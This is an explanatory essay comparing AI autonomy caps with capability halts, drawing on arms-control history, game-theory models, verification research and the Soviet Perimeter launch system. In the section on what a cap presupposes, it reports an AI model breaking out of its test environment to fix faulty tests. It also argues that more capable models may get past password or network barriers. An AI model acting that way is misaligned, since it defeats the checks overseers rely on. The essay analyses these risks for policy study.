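# Whether capping AI autonomy has firmer historical precedent than halting AI capability growth

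## What the claim says and how to judge it

Proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) mostly take one of two forms. A capability halt is a rule or agreement that stops or pauses the development of more capable systems. An autonomy cap allows that development but reserves certain decisions for people, however capable the systems become. Some people argue that history favours the cap because states and firms have been more willing to limit what a machine may decide on its own than what it is able to do. They conclude that a government that wants to restrain AI should start with autonomy caps.

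Both kinds of proposal were in the news in the second half of 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies backed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported a coordinated slowdown and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed one, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said that by "pacing" he did not mean stopping, so his support does not extend to a halt.

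On autonomy, the US Treasury Secretary said the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November that major military actions should always involve a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same month, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described a quarrel over whether people should ever step aside and let superintelligent AI decide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted this. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, took his reply to separate two questions, either of which an autonomy cap could address: whether machines should govern people, and whether they should do more of people's work unaided.

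### Autonomy and capability

Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone permits it. Autonomy is how much a system may decide and do without a person's approval. People easily confuse the two, including when they test for autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy from capability with an example. A user asks an AI model that can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. In the least autonomous version, the user decides what to read and in what order, while the model suggests search terms, summarises a report at the click of a button and offers to complete lines of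 code. In the most autonomous version, the model plans and carries out the research without asking anyone, and the user can only watch or shut it down in an emergency. Three more arrangements lie between these. The model, the tools and the request are the same in all five, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision.

At least one large company already works this way. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme at ExxonMobil that gives every AI agent two grades, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows. The capability grade sets a ceiling, and reviewers then choose the allowed level by asking what could go wrong, who would answer for it and whether anyone could undo it. They rated one data engineering agent as highly capable and deliberately held it to a lower level. The most important step on their scale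 here is from recommending to acting, because a mistake then has direct effects instead of being only bad advice. A programmer can reverse an agent's change to a code repository, but nobody can take back a command to an industrial chemical process. The evidence is modest, because the company is describing its own practice and the agent does office work, but it does show that a firm can deliberately keep a capable agent below its ceiling.

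An AI system cannot be fully autonomous and fully overseen at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a system gains autonomy only as outside direction becomes weaker or less frequent.

Writers on military AI usually describe autonomy by where a person stands relative to "the loop", the cycle of decision and action. With a human in the loop, each action needs a person's approval. A human on the loop can watch the actions and stop them. A human out of the loop has no part in them.

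These terms are imprecise. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues for dropping them, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but only on it if the loop means managing speed and distance. There is more disagreement about the uncrewed aircraft the US Air Force is developing, which take direction from a pilot flying nearby. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. By his standard, the user in the most autonomous version of the research example is out of the loop too. DiNapoli also objects that "in the loop" sets no minimum for what the human must do, so it covers both an officer who weighs the evidence for an hour and one who presses "approve" every four seconds.

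### Four places where a limit can apply

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts arms control by stages in a weapon's life: access to the technology, building and stockpiling, numbers, and use in war. Comparing limits on AI calls for a slightly different division, with a separate category for who or what decides.

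| Where the limit applies | What it forbids | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Researching, testing or building a thing in the first place | A pause in training more capable AI |
| Possession | Making, holding or stockpiling it | The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines |
| Use | Using it at all, or in certain ways | The 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas |
| Delegation | Handing the decision to a machine or a subordinate | The 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have authority to launch nuclear weapons |

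A capability halt is a development ban, at the top of the table, and an autonomy cap is a limit on delegation, at the bottom. Most arms control falls between the two. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas no matter who ordered it, so it is weak evidence that states will reserve decisions for people. The landmine ban made armies give up a weapon they already understood, which differs from giving up a technology before anyone knows what it can do.

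Limits on delegation also differ from use restrictions, which leave a weapon lawful to own, because use restrictions concern what happens to the target, whereas limits on delegation leave the act lawful if the right person decided on it. Limits on delegation can cover people as well as machines. For example, they can cover pre-delegation, in which a leader gives subordinates authority in advance to use if they cannot reach the leader.

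Restrictions on use vary in strictness. An absolute ban, such as "no gas", permits no use, while a conditional rule, such as "bomb only military targets", permits some uses. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that complete bans have generally held better in wartime. A simple line can serve as a focal point that rivals can settle on with little or no negotiation. This matters for autonomy caps because many would be conditional. "No AI may launch a nuclear weapon" is a simple line. "An agent may spend the company's money, but not too much of it without asking" is a conditional rule with a threshold that someone has to set and can later raise.

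Some proposals fit both categories in the table. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that people face more risk as they cede more control to AI systems, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. That is the reasoning behind a cap, but the remedy in the title is a ban on developing fully autonomous agents.

### The two claims at their strongest

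The case for the cap starts from a fact that Zheng and colleagues also use, which is that organisations often require people to seek approval for tasks they could do alone. Such a rule takes nothing valuable away from the organisation. A state that requires a human decision to launch still has its missiles, whereas a state that stops building them has to trust its rivals to stop as well. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Their main illustration is that most states have renounced chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible. If advanced AI is as useful as its developers expect, nobody will give it up either, and the remaining option is to limit who makes the decisions.

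Opponents can grant most of this and still reject the conclusion, arguing that the cap's best precedents look good because they required giving up so little. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary that is confident no leader will hand over a launch decision, says the Biden–Xi agreement was easy because the two men gave up something they would never have considered doing. Officials talk differently about delegation when it brings an advantage. DiNapoli quotes the general in charge of North American air defence, who told the Senate in 2020 that the armed forces had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to act fast enough.

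Opponents also argue that halts have a better record than people remember. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas observes that people remember the weapons that were built and tend to overlook those that were not, of which he lists many. A halt could also target hardware. Lamberth and Scharre note that training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, and that governments can control who gets them.

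A reader could accept the criticisms on both sides and conclude that neither limit has firm precedents. According to CNAS, arms control of any kind is the exception among competing states.

### What a cap offers and what it presupposes

A cap appeals to policymakers because it seems to let a state or firm keep the benefits of capability. A hospital could use the best diagnostic model in the world and still have a doctor sign the prescription. It is hard to say how much of the benefit would survive a cap. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled economic growth from 2025 to 2045 in two extreme cases. In "Tool World" AI only assists people, and in "Agent World" it can replace them and multiply as needed. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World, with a median gap of 2.6 points.

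That gap doesn't measure the effect of an autonomy cap alone, because Tool World also lacks general intelligence and Agent World assumes that someone has solved the safety problems. The reason for the gap is more informative than its size. The supply of human workers and researchers limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. A rule that requires a person at every important decision would bring back some of that limit.

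A cap also assumes that a more capable system will stay within it. A successful halt does not need this assumption, because the system is never built. Older limits on delegation did not need it either, because a missile cannot bypass the officer who holds the key. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers cannot make AI systems docile simply by wanting them to be, and that training for effectiveness tends to make them behave more like agents. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests.

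OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in *Pacing consensus*, Sloan 2026). Developers can make a cap depend less on the model's behavior by placing part of it outside the model, for instance by withholding passwords or network access. But a more capable model is likely to be better at getting past such barriers. A cap may therefore need some limit on capability as well, in which case a precedent for caps alone would support the case for them less than their supporters hope.

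### Five tests of a firm precedent

The same five questions apply to caps and halts.

*Did anyone adopt the limit?* A petition does not count as adoption, however many engineers sign it, but a treaty is not necessary. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status seems to have little effect on whether restraint succeeds, and the successes they identify include tacit understandings, such as American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons. They put more weight on reciprocity, where each side keeps to a limit because the other does, and for as long as it does.

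*Did it hold under pressure?* A limit is under pressure when someone stands to gain by breaking it, perhaps in a war, in a crisis with minutes to decide, or against a competitor that has already cut its staff. The answer is often a matter of degree. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty eventually collapsed, but it counts as a partial success because it restrained two superpowers for years.

*Did keeping the limit mean giving anything up?* This is the test most likely to change the result. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states often write treaties requiring little more than they would have done anyway, so a spotless record may only mean that a limit was shallow. They were answering researchers who had concluded that enforcement matters little because states mostly comply with international agreements. The Biden–Xi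 agreement does badly on this test if AI Frontiers is right about it. Restraint with chemical weapons does better because gas is useful in war. As CNAS points out, even the threat of it forces enemy troops into masks that slow them down and spoil their aim. It can be hard to establish whether a state gave anything up, since that depends on its motives. Maas warns that observers tend to assume a state dropped a technology because it would never have worked, which is true in only some cases.

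*Could others check it?* Inspectors are not always necessary, and the landmine ban requires none, but limits on autonomy are hard to verify. Lamberth and Scharre note that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, that a state could update its software after inspectors leave, and that an adversary probably could not observe what part AI plays in nuclear command. Chips are easier to track, but a halt would also be hard to verify. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic believes a credible slowdown needs several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped.

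*Does the case resemble AI?* A country can run nuclear reactors while agreeing not to enrich uranium. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that no comparable line separates peaceful from harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help someone make a neurotoxin. Maas adds that past restraint often involved projects whose payoff was distant and uncertain and which produced nothing profitable in the meantime, whereas AI companies have products to sell now. Both points mainly weaken the precedents for a halt. The best-known precedents for a cap have a different weakness, because they come from governments and armed forces, whose leaders have their own reasons to keep humans in command. A company that adopts AI agents to save on wages loses part of the saving with every decision it reserves for a person.

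## Theory: when each kind of limit would enforce itself

A limit enforces itself when each side would rather keep it than break it, even without outside enforcement. Most arms control has to work this way because no court or police force can make a nuclear power comply. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when autonomy caps and capability halts would enforce themselves.

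### A game with two rivals

Suppose two states each decide whether to cap the autonomy of their weapons or delegate decisions to machines. A state that delegates while its rival caps gains an advantage, g, perhaps because its forces react faster, and the rival loses the same amount. Each state that delegates also adds a risk, r, to both states, such as a machine starting a war by mistake. If both delegate, their advantages cancel out and each bears both risks.

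| | Payoff | If r = 3 and g = 1 | If r = 1 and g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cap | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One delegates: payoff to that state | g − r | −2 | 3 |
| One delegates: payoff to its rival | −g − r | −4 | −5 |
| Both delegate | −2r each | −6 each | −2 each |

State A's best choice is the same whatever its rival, state B, does. If B caps, A gets 0 by capping and g − r by delegating. If B delegates, A gets −g − r by capping and −2r by delegating. Delegating changes A's payoff by g − r in both cases, so A should delegate if g is larger than r and cap if r is larger.

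When r is 3 and g is 1, capping gives A 0 instead of −2 if B caps, and −4 instead of −6 if B delegates. Both states therefore cap, without needing a treaty, inspectors or trust. When r is 1 and g is 4, delegating gives A 3 instead of 0 if B caps, and −2 instead of −5 if B delegates. Both therefore delegate and get −2, although each would get 0 if both capped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate.

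The first case is good for safety but a poor precedent, because a state that caps autonomy because delegating would hurt it anyway has given nothing up. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this objection to spotless compliance records. The interesting precedents are caps that held when g was larger than r.

Such caps are possible if the rivals face each other year after year. Each state could cap until the other delegates, and then delegate forever. With r at 1 and g at 4, a state that broke the cap would gain 3 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year. Breaking the cap is worthwhile only if the state values each year at less than 60% of the year before. The general threshold is (g − r)/(g + r). The political scientist James Morrow found this kind of reciprocity key to compliance with the laws of war, according to Lamberth and Scharre. Reciprocity depends on noticing the breach. If a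 state gets two years of advantage before its rival finds out, the threshold rises to about 77%, so only more patient states would keep the cap.

### The same game for capability

The game applies equally well to capability growth if "delegate" becomes "build a more capable system" and "cap" becomes "halt". *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, treats both a limit on autonomous weapons and a capability race as prisoner's dilemmas.

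*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses a similar game for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better system, which designs a better one in turn. Each side that builds gains 1, without taking it from its rival, and adds a risk of r to both sides. If r is 3/2, neither side should build. If r is 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If r is 1/4, both build and both are better off than if neither had. That last outcome cannot occur in the weapons game above, where one side's gain is the other's loss. People who think the risk is small therefore have no reason to want a halt, which is a reason to expect more resistance to one. Delegation can also create wealth, in which case the same reasoning applies to a cap.

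Conitzer also drops the assumption that two risky projects are twice as risky as one. If self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, a second project adds no danger. When r is 3/2, each side then prefers to refrain if the other refrains and to build if the other builds, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. A halt would hold in this game as long as each side expected the other to keep it. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two assumptions.

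The two kinds of limit probably fall at different points in that range, which may matter. Two automated launch systems can each misfire separately, so their risks roughly add up. The danger from a superintelligence that escapes control looks more like that of the flammable house, where one is enough to cause the disaster.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that, like real competitors, adjust as they go. They choose how fast to improve their AI while safety advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more capable system is ahead of safety, both firms face some chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leading firm pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety. At intermediate levels, either pattern can sustain itself. The firms care only about profit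 and no government intervenes, so the model gives a reason to think that a pause, at least, could enforce itself.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its players compete for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, and the size of the shared risk doesn't affect whether they deploy or wait. The flammable house helps explain why. If the neighbour is certain to light candles, the risk of fire is the same whatever you do, so it doesn't affect your decision. The two models' results differ largely because of their assumptions about the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning, so both have something to lose.

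None of these numbers are measurements, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which disputes that racing is in a country's own interest, warns that only the ranking of outcomes in such tables deserves much weight. The ranking is still enough to show that whether restraint enforces itself depends on g and r (and on whether the risks add up), not on whether the limit applies to autonomy or capability. Anyone who thinks autonomy caps hold better has to argue that delegation brings a smaller advantage than added capability does, or a risk that leaders take more seriously.

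### Reasons to expect caps to hold

The most natural argument of this kind is that leaders like being in charge. AI Frontiers notes that under China's "Chairman Responsibility System" only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch, and argues that authoritarian leaders are even less likely than elected ones to hand over such decisions. In the game, this reluctance is a private loss, c, that falls only on the state that delegates, so a state gains from delegating only if g is larger than r + c. A leader who commands a more capable missile suffers no such loss, so the two kinds of limit do differ in this respect.

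It may not always favour the cap, though. A leader who fears dying in a surprise attack has to trust somebody to retaliate, and a machine that follows standing orders may look safer than a general with launch authority. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that automation could attract authoritarian governments such as China's because it keeps command centralised. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that it might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, AI's effect on nuclear stability depends on states' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as second-strike capability. That makes sense in terms of g, since a country with missile submarines that would survive an attack gains little by automating its response, while a country that could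 lose its whole arsenal in half an hour might gain a lot.

A state that caps an AI system's autonomy still has the system, so it can also lift the cap quickly if its rival cheats, which makes being the only one to comply less frightening. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty, especially since their view of AI's risks and benefits may change fast. By that reasoning, a halt is more fragile than a cap.

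Simplicity also helps a limit enforce itself. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he developed the idea of focal points, the economist Schelling (1980) argued that such a line has to differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree gives neither side a reason to stop there. "No gas" was a simple limit in the Second World War, whereas allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In Korea the line ran between atomic weapons and all others, and Schelling thought a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to stabilise. Such lines also last because neither side can be sure of finding another in time if one breaks.

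Limits on autonomy and limits on capability can each be simple or open to argument. "A human decides" sounds like a simple rule, but many caps on autonomy would be conditional, and "meaningful human control" is as open to argument as "some gas". A limit on capability could be a matter of degree, such as "no model above a certain level of capability", but "no new training runs" is as simple as "no gas". By Schelling's theory, a total halt should hold better than a slowdown, and a flat rule about nuclear launch should hold better than a sliding scale of supervision. The theory gives little guidance on whether autonomy or capability is the better thing to limit.

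Focal points help people choose between outcomes that would each be stable once reached, such as the two in the flammable house. Mutual restraint is not stable in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and a clear line can't make it stable. When the rivals meet repeatedly, a clear line can help by making it obvious when someone has crossed it. Schelling said there was no assurance that tacit bargaining would succeed in any particular case.

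### What wears a cap down

Speed is the most obvious reward for delegating. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre said there is an incentive to match a rival's faster machines even if the machines make bad decisions. He worried about a "flash war", like the flash crashes in stock markets, in which automated systems escalate before people can step in. In that scenario both g and r are large, but a state that feels outpaced may notice only g.

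Leaders' beliefs about g matter as much as its true size. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that fear of a rival's delegation may do more to push AI into operational and strategic decisions than actual advances in capability. It also attributes much of the delay in cyber operations to working out what the various people in charge want. Handing the decision to a machine might not remove that delay, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

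The reward for delegating also tends to grow as machines improve. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) explains this with Amdahl's law, the principle that the speed of a whole process is limited by the parts that haven't been sped up. If a job has ten steps that each take a person a day and a machine almost no time, automating the first step cuts the job from ten days to nine. Automating the ninth cuts it from two days to one, which doubles the speed. The last human approvals therefore hold up the work most, and companies directly bear the cost of human review. Pistillo and colleagues found that people still make the consequential go or no-go decisions in AI development, but they expect competition to weaken that practice too.

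In the game, a cap can begin in the first numerical column and move into the second. States might agree to it when the machines are unreliable and not very useful, with r at 3 and g at 1. Ten years later, the machines make fewer mistakes and react far faster than any officer, so r has fallen to 1, g has risen to 4, and the same cap has become a prisoner's dilemma. If g reached 9, a state would have to value next year at 80% of this year for reciprocity to hold it back. Halting capability would slow this change, so the two limits conflict less than the debate suggests. But a halt has a similar problem. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI companies expect an early lead to compound once models help build their successors, which would raise the reward for continuing while others stop.

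A limit on autonomy can also be unclear. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, explains that the rule under discussion for autonomous weapons is commonly understood as a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, rather than a ban on a category of weapon, so somebody has to define "meaningful." The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* notes a similar problem in a 2012 Pentagon directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate." Countries can agree to a vague duty more easily than to a ban, but violations are harder to detect.

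A cap on autonomy is also easy to break gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through a series of small decisions that each seem sensible and save some time or money. Reciprocity is poorly suited to preventing such small violations. A state might threaten to drop its own cap if its rival automates nuclear launch, but it is unlikely to do so because the rival has cut the time its officers have to approve a target from 30 seconds to 20.

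### Why checking is harder than it sounds

If g is larger than r, rivals need to see what the other is doing, and letting them look can be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a model of this problem with two states. One could arm in secret, and the other has to decide whether to offer it concessions or take costly action, such as an arms race or a war. Leaving aside how much they discount the future, the first state will keep a deal if

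(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × T − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt, and k is the cost of trying. S is the surplus the deal creates by avoiding conflict and the cost of arming, and T is how much more the cheat would get from arming successfully than from being punished. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

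To take an invented example, if S is 10, T is 30, k is 1 and λ is 0.2, the deal holds when the chance of detection is at least 38%. If spies and satellites alone can provide that chance, the states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspections. If they can't, the arming state has to admit inspectors, who may learn how to attack a base while confirming that it holds no banned weapons. Once they have learned enough, their government may prefer attacking to keeping the deal. An open deal therefore needs enough access to catch cheating but not so much that it becomes unsafe, and sometimes no such level exists. In the model, if this trade-off didn't exist, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

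Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off throughout the history of arms control. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later because satellites could by then count missile silos. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself, and the final treaty relied on more limited ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the kind of device that made this possible, a neutron detector that distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted lookalike, and they know of nothing comparable for AI.

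Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb) to be easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes a few large plants and a lot of time, while turning the material into weapons is quick, small in scale and easy to hide on a military base. A capability halt resembles the first ban because training depends on large stocks of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could count those chips and re-run a sample of the work to check whether a country had reported it truthfully. An autonomy cap resembles the second ban. To prove that a person stands between a warning and a launch, a state would have to show its rival how launch orders travel, and the rival could use that information to cut them off.

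Removing a human approval may take only a software update, so cheating on a cap succeeds quickly. In the example with invented numbers, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the required chance of detection from 38% to 71%. Cheating on a halt is slower, but the gain could be much larger. In the same example, raising T from 30 to 40 raises the required chance to about 63%.

A halt is also hard to check in absolute terms. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites evidence that outsiders could detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a common AI chip, but the figure comes from one analysis and researchers have not looked closely at deliberate concealment. Inspections could expose the commercial and military secrets that data centres hold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes tamper-proof devices on the chips that would confirm compliance without revealing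 anything else. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a trusted third party, but warn that states may doubt its neutrality. The United States, for example, reportedly gathered intelligence through the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

### Desirability and feasibility

In Lamberth and Scharre's account of the arms control record, a limit is more likely to succeed the more desirable and feasible it is. States find a limit desirable when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value, because the weapon causes needless suffering, cannot spare civilians or threatens to destabilise international politics. A limit is feasible when the rule is clear, states can comply and verify that others do, and few countries need to take part.

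Desirability mostly favours the cap, because it requires giving up less and many people find the idea of a machine deciding to kill horrible in itself. The cap does less well on feasibility. States have imperfect control over their armed forces, and Lamberth and Scharre find that rules which someone can break by accident are harder to keep. A tired operator who approves everything on the screen unintentionally breaks the spirit of a cap, whereas nobody trains a frontier model by accident. A few companies and countries control the most advanced chips, but using a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so a general cap on autonomy would also have to bind a much larger group.

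That advantage may not last. Lamberth and Scharre note that the computing power needed to reach a given level of image-recognition performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. A halt that relied on counting chips would have to keep lowering its threshold, and would gradually cover more countries.

They also suggest making limits on military AI easier to check by regulating something visible instead of the software. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whether a person or software controls them. Several Cold War treaties did the same with missiles, limiting whole classes because inspectors could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. The drawback is that this turns a cap on autonomy into a ban on possession, so states can no longer keep the weapon under human control.

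## Case history: who or what may launch nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of governments deciding who or what may issue a lethal order. The American and Soviet arsenals grew for decades, yet in every launch procedure that historians have confirmed, a person had to act before missiles could be launched. Supporters of autonomy caps can fairly claim this as a precedent. How firm it is depends on what the two governments gave up to keep the human role and how close they came to dropping it.

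### The always/never problem

In his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*, the political scientist Peter Feaver described a problem that every nuclear command system faces. Leaders want their weapons always to fire when they give the order and never to fire otherwise, and most measures that help with one goal make the other harder to achieve. For example, a lock that stops a rogue officer from launching can also stop a loyal one who has not received the codes.

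Suppose, using invented numbers, that each officer has a 1% chance of launching without orders and a 1% chance of failing to launch when ordered. If two officers must act together to launch a missile, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to 0.01%, but the chance that a genuine order fails rises to almost 2%. If either officer can launch alone, the two figures swap.

A machine does not hesitate, which helps ensure that weapons always fire when they are supposed to. But it also cannot doubt a warning that looks right in the data, which makes it harder to ensure that they never fire by mistake. General Andrian Danilevich, who oversaw the writing of the Soviet General Staff's main strategy document, recalled in *Cold War Interviews* that the Soviets first worked on preventing unauthorised launches and then turned to "the opposite question" of guaranteeing that the missiles would fire.

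### American letters and locks

In the late 1940s only the US president could order a nuclear attack, and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the bombs. That arrangement became hard to sustain once Soviet forces could destroy Washington before the president had given an order.

Dwight Eisenhower authorised pre-delegation in 1957, and by the end of 1959 several senior commanders held written instructions that let them use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in force anyway, and Lyndon Johnson renewed them.

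Declassified notes of a White House meeting show that, until October 1968, U.S. instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or an accident. These instructions kept a human in the loop but left that person little room for judgment. President Johnson's advisers persuaded him to change them.

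The locks on nuclear weapons came from worry about unauthorized use. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to guard them. In 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the nuclear weapons in Europe. These are switches built into a weapon that keep it from arming until someone enters the right code. Later models also disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

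The air force resisted locks on its own bombers and missiles, because a jammed switch or a missing code could leave it unable to retaliate. According to Bruce Blair, a launch officer for Minuteman missiles in the 1970s, the Strategic Air Command eventually accepted locks on those missiles but kept every code at eight zeros until 1977. The air force has denied this. The navy's submarine missiles carried no permissive action links during the Cold War, partly because a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio.

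The argument in Washington was about which people should hold the authority, so most of it has little bearing on machines. The locks are more relevant to AI because they enforced a limit on delegation without relying on anybody's good intentions. Withholding passwords from an AI agent works the same way. If Blair is right, though, an organisation that dislikes a lock can defeat it by choosing an easily guessed code.

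### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union had a harder version of the same problem. In 1980 Jimmy Carter signed a directive that put the Soviet leadership on the target list, and in 1983 the United States began to place fast Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that the Kremlin feared a Pershing could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

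Soviet communications were also poor. A. S. Kalashnikov, a missile tester who advised the Defence Ministry, calculated that the country could launch only 2% of its missiles after an all-out American strike, according to an interview in *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*. Two research institutes put the figure at 6% and 10%. Even at 10%, Soviet leaders would have had a strong reason to delegate retaliation to other people or to a machine.

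Their solution was Perimeter, which entered service in January 1985. Most accounts agree on how it worked:

1. *Activation.* On warning of an attack, the Soviet leader could switch the system on. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a website about the country's arsenal, describes a "preliminary command" that presumably removed some of the safety locks and authorised the military to retaliate under certain conditions.
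2. *Sensing.* Instruments on the ground looked for the shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. A radar or satellite warning was apparently not enough, because the conditions included confirmed detonations on home territory.
3. *Loss of contact.* The system then tried to reach political and military leaders, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. If they were still there, the decision remained theirs.
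4. *The duty crew.* Three or four officers sat in a concrete sphere deep underground outside Moscow. Hoffman says they had a checklist with three questions: whether the switch was on, whether the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders were dead, and whether there was evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three answers were yes, they had the authority to launch.
5. *Command rockets.* The crew would fire a few heavily protected rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

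The Soviet military tested the last step on 13 November 1984. According to *The Dead Hand* (Smith 2009), a missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile was launched from a silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites recorded both launches, but neither seemed unusual.

Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist who worked on Perimeter, saw a safety benefit in it. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. A leader with a doubtful warning and a few minutes to act could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Without it, he might launch at once for fear of losing the chance. Delegation can therefore make an accidental war less likely. The two-state game in the theory section leaves out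 this possibility because it treats every act of delegation as an added risk. Yarynich later doubted the whole apparatus, including the practice of keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

### Whether anyone built a fully automatic version

Hoffman uses the name "Dead Hand" only for a version with no crew. The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman* quotes his description of computers that would store the warning and attack data and then order retaliation "without human control". According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of his book, one motive was the Soviet military's worry that human operators might have pangs of conscience. Hoffman says planners drew up the design but backed off because even they thought it too risky to trust computers with the decision.

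People who worked for the Soviet state contradict one another. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) collected much of the testimony in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, including the accounts by Danilevich and Kalashnikov. They conducted the interviews for a Pentagon contractor in the years around the Soviet collapse. The testimony became public only in 2009, through the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

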